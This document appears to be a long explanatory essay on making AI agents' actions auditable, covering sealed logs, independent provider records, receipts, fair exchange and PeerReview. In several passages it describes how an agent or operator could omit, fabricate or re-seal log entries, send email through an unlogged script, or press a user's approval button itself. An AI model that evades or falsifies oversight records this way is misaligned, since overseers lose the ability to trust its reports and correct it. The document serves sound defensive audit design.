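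This can show who wrote a text, but not what actions the agent took. If the text of the firm's fourth email had survived, a watermark might show that the agent drafted it, but not that it sent it. The operator would have to add the watermark in advance. Nian and colleagues accept that the method can't check compliance with a policy or repair a falsified record. They also note that they developed all three tools themselves and have not yet combined them in a complete audit of one system.

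### Who can misreport

Bugs in the harness can cause all three faults. A discarded reply leaves an omission, a mismatched result alters an entry, and an error stored as "completed" records a success that never happened. The harness's developers can also leave things out by design, since they choose what to log. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call whose entry omits the query and the data returned. No entry would be missing, but no one could tell from the log whether the agent had read confidential records. In their other example, a policy check blocks an email, and the agent then changes it and sends it with a person's approval. If the log shows only the final email, it looks like a routine message.

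The operator can modify the harness, switch off logging for certain tools or edit the file afterwards. The operator can also change the machine's clock, which set the timestamps in the transcripts that *Ring-0 by Default* examined. A seal could expose some later edits, but not a false entry written by the harness itself.

Anything that runs with the harness's permissions may have the same power over the log file as the harness. This can include an installed skill, another company's tool, an unrelated program under the same user account, or the agent itself if it has a shell. An outsider may not need access to the machine to affect the log, as the tests with chat messages showed. A service can also return a false result, which even a harness that works correctly will log exactly as received.

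In Zhao's example, the value of the agent's log to the firm depends on how the firm set up the harness. Suppose the agent had no shell, could send email only through one tool, and couldn't write to the log, and the harness blocked any action it couldn't log. The missing entry for the fourth email would then suggest that a person or another program had used the account, unless the operator had interfered or the harness had a bug. If the agent had a shell, it could have sent that email from a script, and the firm could infer very little from the missing entry.

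## Sealing a log, and what a seal cannot show

An operator, or any program with write access to the file, can edit a harness's log months after the agent acted. Developers usually add a seal, a set of hashes or signatures that exposes later changes. The cryptography is decades old and works well, but how much a seal proves depends on who holds the keys and whether anyone outside the firm has a copy of the latest hash. A seal also cannot show that the agent sent an email if the harness never logged it.

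### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 32 bytes. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a quite different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

Hashing each entry separately wouldn't protect a log, because someone could delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain therefore feeds each hash into the next:

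h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose someone changes the recipient in the second of three entries. The stored h(2) no longer matches the entry. If they recalculate h(2), then h(3) no longer matches. Deleting the entry or swapping it with its neighbour breaks the chain in the same way.

The last hash depends on all the entries and their order, so a harness that signs h(3) has in effect signed all three entries. Anyone with the harness's public key can check them.

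### Why the owner can start again

An operator who has the signing key can remove an entry, recalculate every later hash and sign the new last one, leaving a log with no visible flaw. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source package that chains agents' records, gives the example of deleting an embarrassing day and re-sealing the file. One recorder takes about 48 microseconds to hash and store an entry, so at that speed an operator could re-seal 100,000 entries in about five seconds.

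Cutting a log short is even easier. If the operator deletes the last ten entries, the remaining hashes are still correct, and the operator only has to sign the new last hash.

### Keys that no longer exist

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with a different opponent, an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. Their method makes the machine forget the keys it used for earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version, set out the steps:

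1. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A(0), and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy.
2. For entry j, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes a message authentication code over the newest hash. This code is a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the current key, A(j).
3. The machine computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases A(j).

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key A(501). Hash functions can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover A(300) and forge a replacement for entry 300. The trusted machine can start from A(0), derive every key and check every code. It will also detect a block of deleted entries, because the intruder can't fill the gap. When the log closes normally, the logging machine writes a final entry and erases the last key, so nobody can later cut the file short and make it look finished.

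The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A(j). The trusted machine can give an auditor the encryption key for a single entry, which lets the auditor read that entry but not forge it.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once intruders control the logging machine, they can make it write whatever they want. Cryptography can't stop them from deleting the file, and nobody finds out until the trusted machine next checks the log. The scheme would be unnecessary if the two machines always had a fast, reliable connection, because the logging machine could then send each entry to the trusted machine as it was written.

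Evolving keys help protect an AI agent's log against an attack that comes late. If a malicious document gets the agent to rewrite Tuesday's entries on Thursday, Tuesday's keys are already gone, even if the agent can read everything the harness can. They don't protect against the operator, which controls the machine from the start and can keep a copy of A(0). Kelsey later acknowledged, in a message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

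### A copy of the last hash somewhere else

To detect changes to a log, someone other than the operator needs a record of its earlier state. A checkpoint is a short description of a log's state at one moment, typically the number of entries and the latest hash. Suppose the firm gives its client a checkpoint at the end of March. If the firm rewrites a March entry in April, the recalculated hash for the end of March won't match the one in the client's checkpoint. If the firm cuts the log off at a point before the end of March, the log will have fewer entries than the number in the checkpoint.

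It matters who keeps the copy. Zorz notes that a witness run by the vendor gives the vendor's customers no assurance. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, likewise argues that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may expose tampering but still requires readers to trust the operator.

A simple alternative is to send a hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. The operator can't get a March timestamp in April, so it can't pass off a new log as an old one. But it could have two versions stamped in March and later produce whichever suits it. Publishing the checkpoint in a log that anyone can read makes this harder, because a reader can see both versions.

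A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it, so the operator can still rewrite later entries until the next checkpoint. An operator who wants to falsify the log must therefore do so before that checkpoint. If they omit an email by then, the false log still gets a valid seal. An operator who realises only months later that the email is embarrassing is too late to remove it undetected.

### Proofs for a log of a million entries

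A chain is awkward to check against a checkpoint. To confirm that entry 300 belongs to a log of a million entries, a reader needs every link from there to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with four records. Writing h1 to h4 for the hashes of the four records, the tree is:

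- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

The root is the checkpoint's hash. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's keeper sends the record with h4 and h12. The reader hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the root. A proof takes two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more.

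A million entries fit in a tree with 20 levels of branching, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain, a randomly chosen entry would need half a million hashes on average, about 16 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach give a looser limit for the tree of twice the depth, here 40 hashes or 1,280 bytes, because their proofs also include the path to the newest entry. In their comparison, on a log of 80 million events, the proof took about 3 kilobytes with the tree and might take 800 megabytes with a chain.

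The tree also lets a reader check, using a few hashes, that a log has only grown. The specification for Certificate Transparency 2.0, the IETF's system of public logs for website certificates, includes the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The old root is still a node in the new tree, so the keeper sends a single hash covering entries 5 to 7. The reader combines it with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the keeper had changed any of the original four entries, it could not supply a hash that passes this check. The hashes sent for such a check are called a consistency proof, and a log of a million entries needs at most 21 of them.

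These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows nobody will audit a particular checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries it covers.

### Different histories for different readers

An operator could also keep two logs, one for the client that leaves out the email to the newspaper and one for an insurer that includes it. Each log would have a sound tree, valid signatures and checkpoints consistent with one another, so the client and the insurer could both audit their copies every week and find nothing wrong. Security researchers call this a split view, a fork or equivocation.

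The readers can discover it by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints that give the same number of entries but different hashes prove that the keeper has misbehaved. The IETF specification calls this comparison gossip, but leaves open how to organise it. Crosby and Wallach require anyone who submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint on to auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

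Readers don't always know of one another, so newer designs add witnesses, several independent parties that cosign each checkpoint. Readers reject any checkpoint without the witnesses' signatures, so an operator who wanted to show two readers different histories would have to get the witnesses to cosign both. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses this design for logs of agent runs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft for website certificates, similarly combines the issuer's signature with those of parties that check its log.

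### A recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these parts in one system. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what was executed and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning. It then seals the events in three layers:

1. Each event includes the hash of the one before it.
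2. Every 100 events form a batch with its own tree, whose root is M(t).
3. The recorder links the batches with R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)) and posts R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it.

For each batch, the blockchain stores 32 bytes and a pointer to the previous batch, but not the events themselves. Posting R(t) to the blockchain is called anchoring.

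The researchers tested this on logs of 10,000 synthetic events. They made each kind of change at ten positions and counted how many of the changes a verifier caught.

| Change | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

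The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The trees detected those changes, but the edits in this test did not alter the other stored hashes. An operator who rebuilt the chain and the trees after an edit would in effect have forked the log, and the verifier caught no forks without anchoring. The last column therefore matters most to a reader who distrusts the operator.

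The researchers measured the computation that each posting required and projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, batches of 100 leave the newest events unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the $2.30 cost to $22.95. An operator could also lengthen this period by delaying anchoring, so someone has to check that the postings arrive on schedule.

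Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides have agreed on one in advance. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on either. Readers still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or the operator could anchor a second history under another account. If the operator destroys the events, the anchored hash shows only that a log once existed.

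The paper lists completeness as a non-goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, no layer of the seal will show it. NovaFabric has the same limit. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, and it recorded every expected model call and every tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But its completeness score, measured against the kinds of evidence that each of ten scenarios was supposed to produce, averaged only 0.652, because the system doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. It also drops events when its local storage is full, because it is designed not to hold up the agent. Whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false record that no later check will catch.

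### Claims, verdicts and possible worlds

One might hope that better cryptography will eventually fill this gap. Zhao proves that it can't, given certain assumptions about who writes which records.

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies, before anyone looks at the records, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's statement that a person approves every external email is too vague. Zhao narrows it to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of the firm's approval policy, P-7. Under P-7, the approval must be a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, although one grant may cover a batch of documents.

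There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an action covered by the claim violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of them complied.
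- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

Zhao's model has an audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, and independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server. In this model, the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers' records are always accurate, and the audited party can't alter or forge them. If such a record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

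In this model, a world is one complete history of the period, including what happened and what each party recorded. A decision rule uses only the records. It is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

The central lemma is that if two worlds have identical records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. It can't be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because the claim is true in the other.

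Suppose the agent sends two emails with valid grants and logs both. In another world, it also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both worlds, so the lemma applies to anyone who reads only that log.

### What follows from the lemma

Zhao derives three corollaries, each of which describes evidence that can never be enough to support a claim.

**Coverage.** If the audited party could always have taken one more action that violated the policy without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported". If the claim is already false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, adding a violating action that the audited party doesn't record gives a second world where the claim is false but the auditor sees the same records. By the lemma, a sound rule then can't return "supported" in either world.

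Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a file. If the independent records don't show that approval, no sound rule can return "supported" for the claim that the action was authorized, because the agent's log could show an approval that nobody gave. An independent record of an approval that omits the recipient isn't enough either, since the person might have approved sending the file to someone else.

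**Integrity and completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the audited party's own entries can't justify a finding of "supported" if that party could omit a violating action, as in the coverage case. An action that was never logged breaks no signature and changes no checkpoint, so a stronger hash function or a more trustworthy witness wouldn't help.

Refuting a claim is much easier than proving it. By Zhao's proposition, if the records show an action covered by the claim, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records. To show that its agent always had approval, a firm needs an independent record of everything relevant the agent did. A critic can refute that claim with one exception, such as a single email, even if the rest of the evidence has disappeared.

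These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. The firm would also need some assurance that no email could bypass the gateway, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

### The four emails

Zhao's example contains all the difficulties in one month of records. The agent's settings let it email any domain and include an approval step, but they don't show what it sent, so the claim about March can't be decided from the settings alone. The emails themselves were as follows.

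| Email | What the records contain | Finding for the email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | A grant, an agent entry and a gateway entry that agree on recipient and attachment | Meets P-7 |
| tx-23 | An agent entry with a chat confirmation and a gateway delivery; no grant in a complete server log | Violates P-7 |
| tx-31 | An agent entry that names no grant and has no correlation identifier; the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
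| Fourth email | A gateway delivery from the agent's account; no agent entry and no matching grant | Undecidable |

The claim as a whole is contradicted because tx-23 alone refutes it, whatever the firm finds out about tx-31 or the fourth email. The firm could reopen the question only by showing that the server's log was incomplete when a grant for tx-23 might have been issued.

If tx-23 had a valid grant after all, the claim would be undecidable because of the other two emails. Zhao warns against treating tx-31 as a violation. Its grant is missing from the surviving records but may have existed. The auditor should report the lost hour separately, as a record-keeping failure.

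The firm would need two further records to reach "supported". A backup of the server's log might contain the grant for tx-31, and the gateway might have recorded which program sent the fourth email. If a person's own mail program sent it, the email falls outside the claim, which covers only what the agent sent. The claim is then supported if the gateway's log is complete for March and the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant. But if the agent sent the fourth email, and no grant for it could have been in the lost hour, the claim is contradicted again.

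The agent's log is sealed with signatures and a hash chain, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have removed the fourth entry and rebuilt the chain. An outside checkpoint made soon after the email was sent could rule out a later deletion, but not the possibility that the entry was never written.

### If the audited party invents entries

The assumption that an agent's side never invents an action looks doubtful for the systems described so far. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which proposes that services sign receipts, says a compromised or faulty agent can fabricate, omit or alter records in its own traces. Zhao also cites the test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

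The lemma and the three corollaries still hold without the assumption. They depend on pairs of worlds with the same records, and allowing a new kind of dishonesty adds worlds without removing any. So a sealed log is no better as proof of completeness than before, and the case for an independent record is stronger.

The proposition is weakened more, because its proof uses the assumption to establish that the action took place. For tx-23, the gateway shows that someone using the agent's account sent the email, but Zhao relies on the agent's own entry to show that it was the agent. The email went to a newspaper, so an employee who leaked the document through the shared account and could write to the agent's log would have an obvious motive to add an entry blaming the agent. If that is possible, the finding for tx-23 changes from a violation to undecidable, as does the verdict on the March claim.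 The gateway's record of which program connected would settle whether the agent sent the email, as it would for the fourth email.

Invented entries can also make a violation look like compliance. P-7 is fairly safe from this, because the grants come from a server that the agent's team doesn't control. Suppose the policy instead required the agent to scan every attachment for client names, and only the harness recorded the scans. An entry for a scan would prove that the scan took place only under Zhao's assumptions. Without them, the harness could have written the entry even if no scan took place, so no sound rule could return "supported".

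Zhao's practical advice, which is more cautious than the model, is to reconcile the agent's log with an independent record in both directions. Looking up each gateway delivery in the agent's log finds omissions. Looking up each agent entry in the gateway's log finds invented emails, and this second check is useful only if someone might invent an entry.

### If the independent writer is wrong

Errors by the gateway or the authorization server are more damaging, because every definite verdict relies on at least one of them. If the gateway fails to log an email that had no grant, the auditor may declare the March claim supported when it is false. If the server loses a grant and nobody notices, the auditor will call a properly approved email a violation. The auditor could call tx-31 "undecidable", instead of wrongly calling it a violation, because the firm knew that an hour was missing.

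Sealing the gateway's log doesn't solve this, because the argument about integrity and completeness applies to it as much as to the agent's log. A third record, such as the one on the recipient's mail server, could help, but it might have gaps too.

Taken strictly, the lemma means that if any record might be wrong in any way, a sound rule must always answer "undecidable", because every set of records is consistent with a world in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. Auditors of company accounts don't demand such certainty. They work with samples and with thresholds for how large an error matters, both of which Zhao leaves aside.

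A second record is valuable even if it is fallible. Suppose the gateway misses one email in 1,000, the agent's log misses one in 100, and the failures are unrelated. Only one email in 100,000 would then be missing from both. These rates are invented, and the independence matters more than the exact numbers. If both logs sit on the same server and a full disk stops them together, the second record adds almost nothing for emails sent during that time. The same is true if someone deliberately sends an email by a route that neither log covers.

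The assumption about approvals is also open to doubt, especially when agents are involved. Zhao treats an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own. An agent that can operate the user's browser while the user is signed in might be able to press the approval button itself. The server would then issue a genuine grant and record it accurately, and tx-19 would appear to meet P-7 although no person had approved it. The firm could guard against this by asking for approval on a device that the agent can't reach.

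## A record written by the provider of the tool or service

Zhao's proofs require a record that the audited party does not write, and the service on which the agent acted is the obvious candidate to write it. Most banks, code hosts and mail gateways kept logs long before agents used them. Zhao compares using such logs to the way financial auditors start from a third party's confirmation and trace it into a company's books. A provider's log is usually the best evidence that an action took place, but it is weaker evidence of who was behind the action, and weaker still when the provider may be at fault.

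### At the point of effect

The mail gateway logs the request it receives, regardless of what the agent reports sending. An agent might tell its user that it emailed outside counsel when it emailed a newspaper, or it might send the email from a script that the harness never logged. In both cases, the gateway's log shows the newspaper's address, because the email has to pass through the gateway. A hash of the attachment is useful for the same reason, but only if the gateway computes it from the file it receives, since a hash copied from the agent is still a self-report.

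A gateway can still log too little. Zhao found that an IETF working-group draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields. These include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A gateway that kept only those fields could show that the agent had sent an email but not who received it.

A component at the point of effect can also refuse a request. Zhao recommends that the firm's gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, which would have stopped tx-23, the email to the newspaper. If the gateway also kept a copy of each grant, an auditor could probably resolve tx-31. The authorization server signs its grants, so the auditor could verify the copy even though the server lost its own log for that hour.

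The same advantage applies when the service is the victim. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so it did not depend entirely on OpenAI's records.

### What the provider cannot observe

A provider receives a request without the conversation that led to it, so the entry in its gateway's log would be the same whether or not the agent understood the user.

Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the user through the operator, the main agent and any subagents to the service. The service receives a specific request and a credential. A valid credential shows that the caller may use the service, but not whose authority the caller is exercising or for what task. One resulting failure is what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who has no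 right to take that action.

The provider's record also covers only its own service, so an auditor needs logs from every service the agent could reach. The operator usually supplies the list of those services.

When an agent and a person share an account, the provider can't tell which one made a call, so the fourth email in Zhao's example can't be attributed to either one.

### Repairing attribution

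A delegated credential identifies both the program that makes a request and the user on whose behalf it acts. Zhao's firm uses OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access without the user's password. The agent is registered under its own name. When a user approves an email, the authorization server issues a signed token containing the grant, and the agent can present this token with its request. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, goes further. It requires a system to link each action to the user, the service account, the particular agent, the session and the permissions each identity had at the time.

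For the fourth email, each additional field would let the auditor establish something more:

| What the gateway records | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Account only | Someone or something with access to the account sent the email |
| Account and connecting program | Whether it came through the agent's program or a person's mail program |
| User and grant as well | Whose approval the sender presented, and whether it covered this recipient and file |
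| Correlation identifier as well | Which task and harness entry the email claims to belong to |

Even logs that nobody has falsified can be hard to match without a correlation identifier, which is shared between systems. In an example from tianpan.co's blog post *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a user asks an agent to "send the Q2 report to my CFO". The chat interface, the harness, the email tool and the email provider each assign the request a different identifier, and none passes its identifier on. Engineers then have to match entries by user and approximate time, although the systems' clocks differ by several hundred milliseconds. The post recommends creating one identifier when the user makes the request and passing it through all four systems.

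Suppose the firm's agent sent the same file to the same lawyer twice within a minute and logged only one of the emails. The gateway would record two nearly identical deliveries. Without a shared identifier, an auditor could tell that the agent had failed to log an email but might not know which one. That would matter if a user had approved the first email and then withdrawn the approval.

These repairs have limits. The identifier comes from the operator's side, so a faulty harness could omit it or attach the label tx-19 to a different email. The gateway should also assign its own message number. A credential identifies the key but not who used it. An employee who can read the file containing the agent's token can send an email that the gateway will attribute to the agent. Conversely, if an agent controls a signed-in user's browser, the service will attribute the agent's actions to the user.

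### When the provider is at fault

The firm's IT department has little reason to lie about an email, but an outside provider may be a party to the dispute. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier $5,000, and a bug causes the service to pay twice. The service could add a second request to its log and blame the agent. If it had lost the request instead, it could deny receiving one. It could also tell the agent that the payment had succeeded, and later change its log to show that it had returned an error.

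The harness's log might contradict all of this, but the operator controls that log. A court would have one party's word against the other's.

It helps if the harness and the service both sign what they send. If the harness signs each request together with a unique number, the service can't produce a second signed request that the harness never made. If the service signs its reply, it can't later claim to have returned something else. The reply may still be false, for example if the service reports a payment it never made, but the operator can prove what the service reported.

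### What counts as a receipt

A receipt from a service should show what the service received as well as when. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) points out that a receipt for ordinary certified mail shows only that something arrived. It defines certified electronic mail more strictly, requiring the receipt to certify the contents. A payment service could issue such a receipt by hashing the request and its reply, and signing both hashes together with the time.

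Developers also use "receipt" for records that the operator signs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness runs each tool and creates a receipt with hashes of the tool's input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for an email search that never ran. This is a useful check on the model, but the operator can still forge receipts. The design uses a message authentication code, so anyone with the key to verify a receipt can also create one.

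Figuera found similar arrangements elsewhere. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent platform signs the record. In a draft by Farley, a proxy between the agent and its tools signs it for whoever operates the proxy. In Figuera's own design, the service signs the record, which adds a writer outside the operator's control.

Even a receipt from the service mainly protects whoever holds it. An operator can use a receipt to show that a bank accepted a payment request, but can also throw away the receipt for an embarrassing email, so an auditor still needs the provider's log to find actions the operator has produced no receipt for.

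### Who signs first

The service may want a signature too, because a signed request proves that the customer ordered the payment. But whichever side signs first may not get the other's signature. The service can keep the harness's signed request and never return a receipt, or the operator can keep the service's signed receipt and never sign the request.

This is the fair exchange problem. An exchange is fair if each party ends up with the item it expected, or neither learns anything more about the other's item. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) credits Pagnia and Gärtner's 1999 work with the result that two parties can't guarantee this without a third. Even and Yacobi had published a proof in 1980, which Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, summarise. Applied to the harness and the service, it goes as follows:

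1. Assume that a fair protocol exists for two parties who don't trust each other. It consists of rounds of messages and must eventually end.
2. In some round, n, the harness first has enough information to obtain the service's receipt.
3. The service will complete round n only if it already has enough to obtain the harness's signature, from some earlier round.
4. After that earlier round, the service has what it wants and the harness doesn't. If the service stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the assumption.

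Reversing the order puts the service at risk instead. An extra acknowledgement doesn't help, because one party still has to send the last message without knowing whether the other will respond.

According to Even and colleagues, the 1980 result covers protocols in which a single message takes the recipient from knowing nothing about a signature to being able to compute all of it. Their own protocol avoids such a message by having the parties take turns revealing their secrets one bit at a time. If one party stops early, the other needs roughly twice as much computing time to work out the missing bits.

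The parties also need some assurance that the bits they receive are genuine, so each prepares many pairs of secrets. The other party receives one secret from each pair in advance, without the sender knowing which, and can then compare the bits with the secrets it already has. To cheat, a sender would have to corrupt at least one secret in every pair without being detected. With 20 pairs and an even chance of detection for each, this would succeed about once in a million attempts.

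This makes the exchange approximately fair only if the parties have similar computing power, and a small firm has much less than a large cloud provider. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires an identified process that everyone trusts in advance, even in a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time.

The simplest solution is for a trusted third party to collect both items, check them and pass them on. To reduce the third party's workload, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that calls on it only if someone cheats or crashes. Either side can force a timely and fair end without the other's cooperation. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* similarly uses a judge whom honest parties never need and who keeps no record of earlier rulings. The third party must still be honest and eventually available. Pagnia and colleagues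 conjecture that it also needs storage that survives a crash.

It also matters whether someone can undo the action. Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first, because a trusted party can take it back if the other side doesn't deliver. A trusted party can often reverse a card payment but can't recall an email to a newspaper. A missing receipt in an agent's records is ambiguous, because the service may have refused to sign, crashed or replied over a slow network, and the email may have gone out in any of these cases.

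### PeerReview

PeerReview accepts this ambiguity but makes most other kinds of misreporting provable. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed it for networks whose computers, called nodes, belong to organisations that may not trust one another. Suppose that the harness and the payment service are both nodes, each with a signing key linked to its identity. A payment request would go through these steps:

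1. The harness adds the request to its own hash-chained log. It sends the request with a signed statement of the new entry's number and hash, called an authenticator, which commits it to that entry and everything before it.
2. The service checks the signature and logs the request together with the harness's authenticator. It can't log a request that the harness never sent, because it would have no authenticator for it.
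3. The service returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator for its own entry. The harness can now prove that the service logged the request.
4. Each side forwards the other's authenticators to the other's witnesses, a group of nodes assigned to check on it. The witnesses ask for the log entries between two authenticators. If a node has kept different logs for different readers, no single chain of entries will match all its authenticators.
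5. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with those in the log. Any difference is proof of a fault, and other nodes can check it for themselves.

PeerReview calls a node "exposed" when there is proof that it misbehaved. If a service doesn't acknowledge a request, the harness sends a challenge to the service's witnesses, who forward it to the service. Until the service responds, other nodes treat it only as "suspected", but they can refuse to deal with it. An honest service on a slow connection can clear itself by answering. PeerReview thus copes with the fair exchange problem without guaranteeing the harness a receipt, because a service that withholds one may lose its customers.

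In the double payment, the service could produce only one authenticated request, so it couldn't blame the agent for the second payment. Haeberlen and colleagues tested a similar kind of dishonesty in a shared email system, where three nodes that held copies of an item replied that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the user who had stored the item and the user who asked for it were never online at the same time.

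#### What PeerReview assumes

The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

- Each node's software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can find two texts with the same hash or work backwards from a hash.
- Each key belongs to one known node, and nobody can forge a correct node's signature.
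- Witnesses have a reference copy of the software they check.
- At least one member of the group formed by a node and its witnesses is correct.

An AI model often violates the first assumption because its replies to the same prompt may vary. Haeberlen and colleagues handle ordinary randomness by saving the starting value of the random number generator, but an auditor of a hosted model may have neither that value nor the model. One could instead log the model's replies as inputs and replay only the harness. The replay would show whether the harness carried out the replies correctly, but not whether a payment the model requested was justified.

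A bank is also unlikely to give witnesses its software and its customers' records. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive parts of a system out of the replay. They also suggest that some applications could keep the signed record but check it in other ways, such as against written rules or in court. The second option seems to suit agents better, because the signed acknowledgements are useful even if nobody can replay the bank's software.

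PeerReview can't check whether a node reports the outside world truthfully. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A service that returns false search results poses the same problem. PeerReview also detects a fault only if the fault affects a message that reaches a correct node. So if the operator sends an improper request and the service agrees to hide it, the other nodes may find nothing wrong.

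#### What it costs

Signing adds a negligible delay compared with a model's response time. For an almost empty request to a file server, the average round trip rose from 78 to 1,624 microseconds, mostly because of the signatures.

Checking takes more resources. With two witnesses per server, each server also had to replay the work of two others, and its capacity fell to about a third, although it could postpone the checks until quiet periods. In the email system, five witnesses per node raised network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A year of one node's log took up just under 125 gigabytes.

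The amount of network traffic PeerReview adds also depends on how certain detection has to be. The researchers estimated that if up to a tenth of the nodes might be faulty and PeerReview had to catch every detectable fault, the email system could grow to about 130 nodes on 2007 home broadband. If they accepted one-in-a-million chances of failure, the limit rose to more than 10,000 nodes.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

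Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures from several parties for an agent's purchases. Its signed authorisations are called mandates. PayPal describes earlier Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* now has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Either can be open, which sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which covers one specific purchase.

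Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a printer for up to $300 while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that contain the limits and the agent's public key. A "trusted surface", an interface that must not use a language model, shows them to the user and obtains a signature.
2. The agent finds a printer for $280, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the item and price.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, both tied to the hash of that checkout.
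4. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the Payment Mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and sends the credential to its payment processor.
5. The processor returns a signed Payment Receipt to the agent and the credential provider. The merchant returns a Checkout Receipt. Each receipt refers to the hash of the mandate it answers.

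If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase and sign the closed mandates in place of the agent. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's authorisation, so the later signature also covers the merchant's.

| Document | Who signs or issues it | What it proves in a dispute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The merchant offered this item at this price | Whether the item arrived |
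| Open mandates | User, through the trusted surface | The user's key approved these limits for this agent key | What the user understood |
| Closed mandates, user present | User | The user's key approved this exact purchase | Whether the screen matched what the user signed |
| Closed mandates, user absent | Agent | Someone with the agent's key accepted this checkout | Whether the model chose it or another program used the key |
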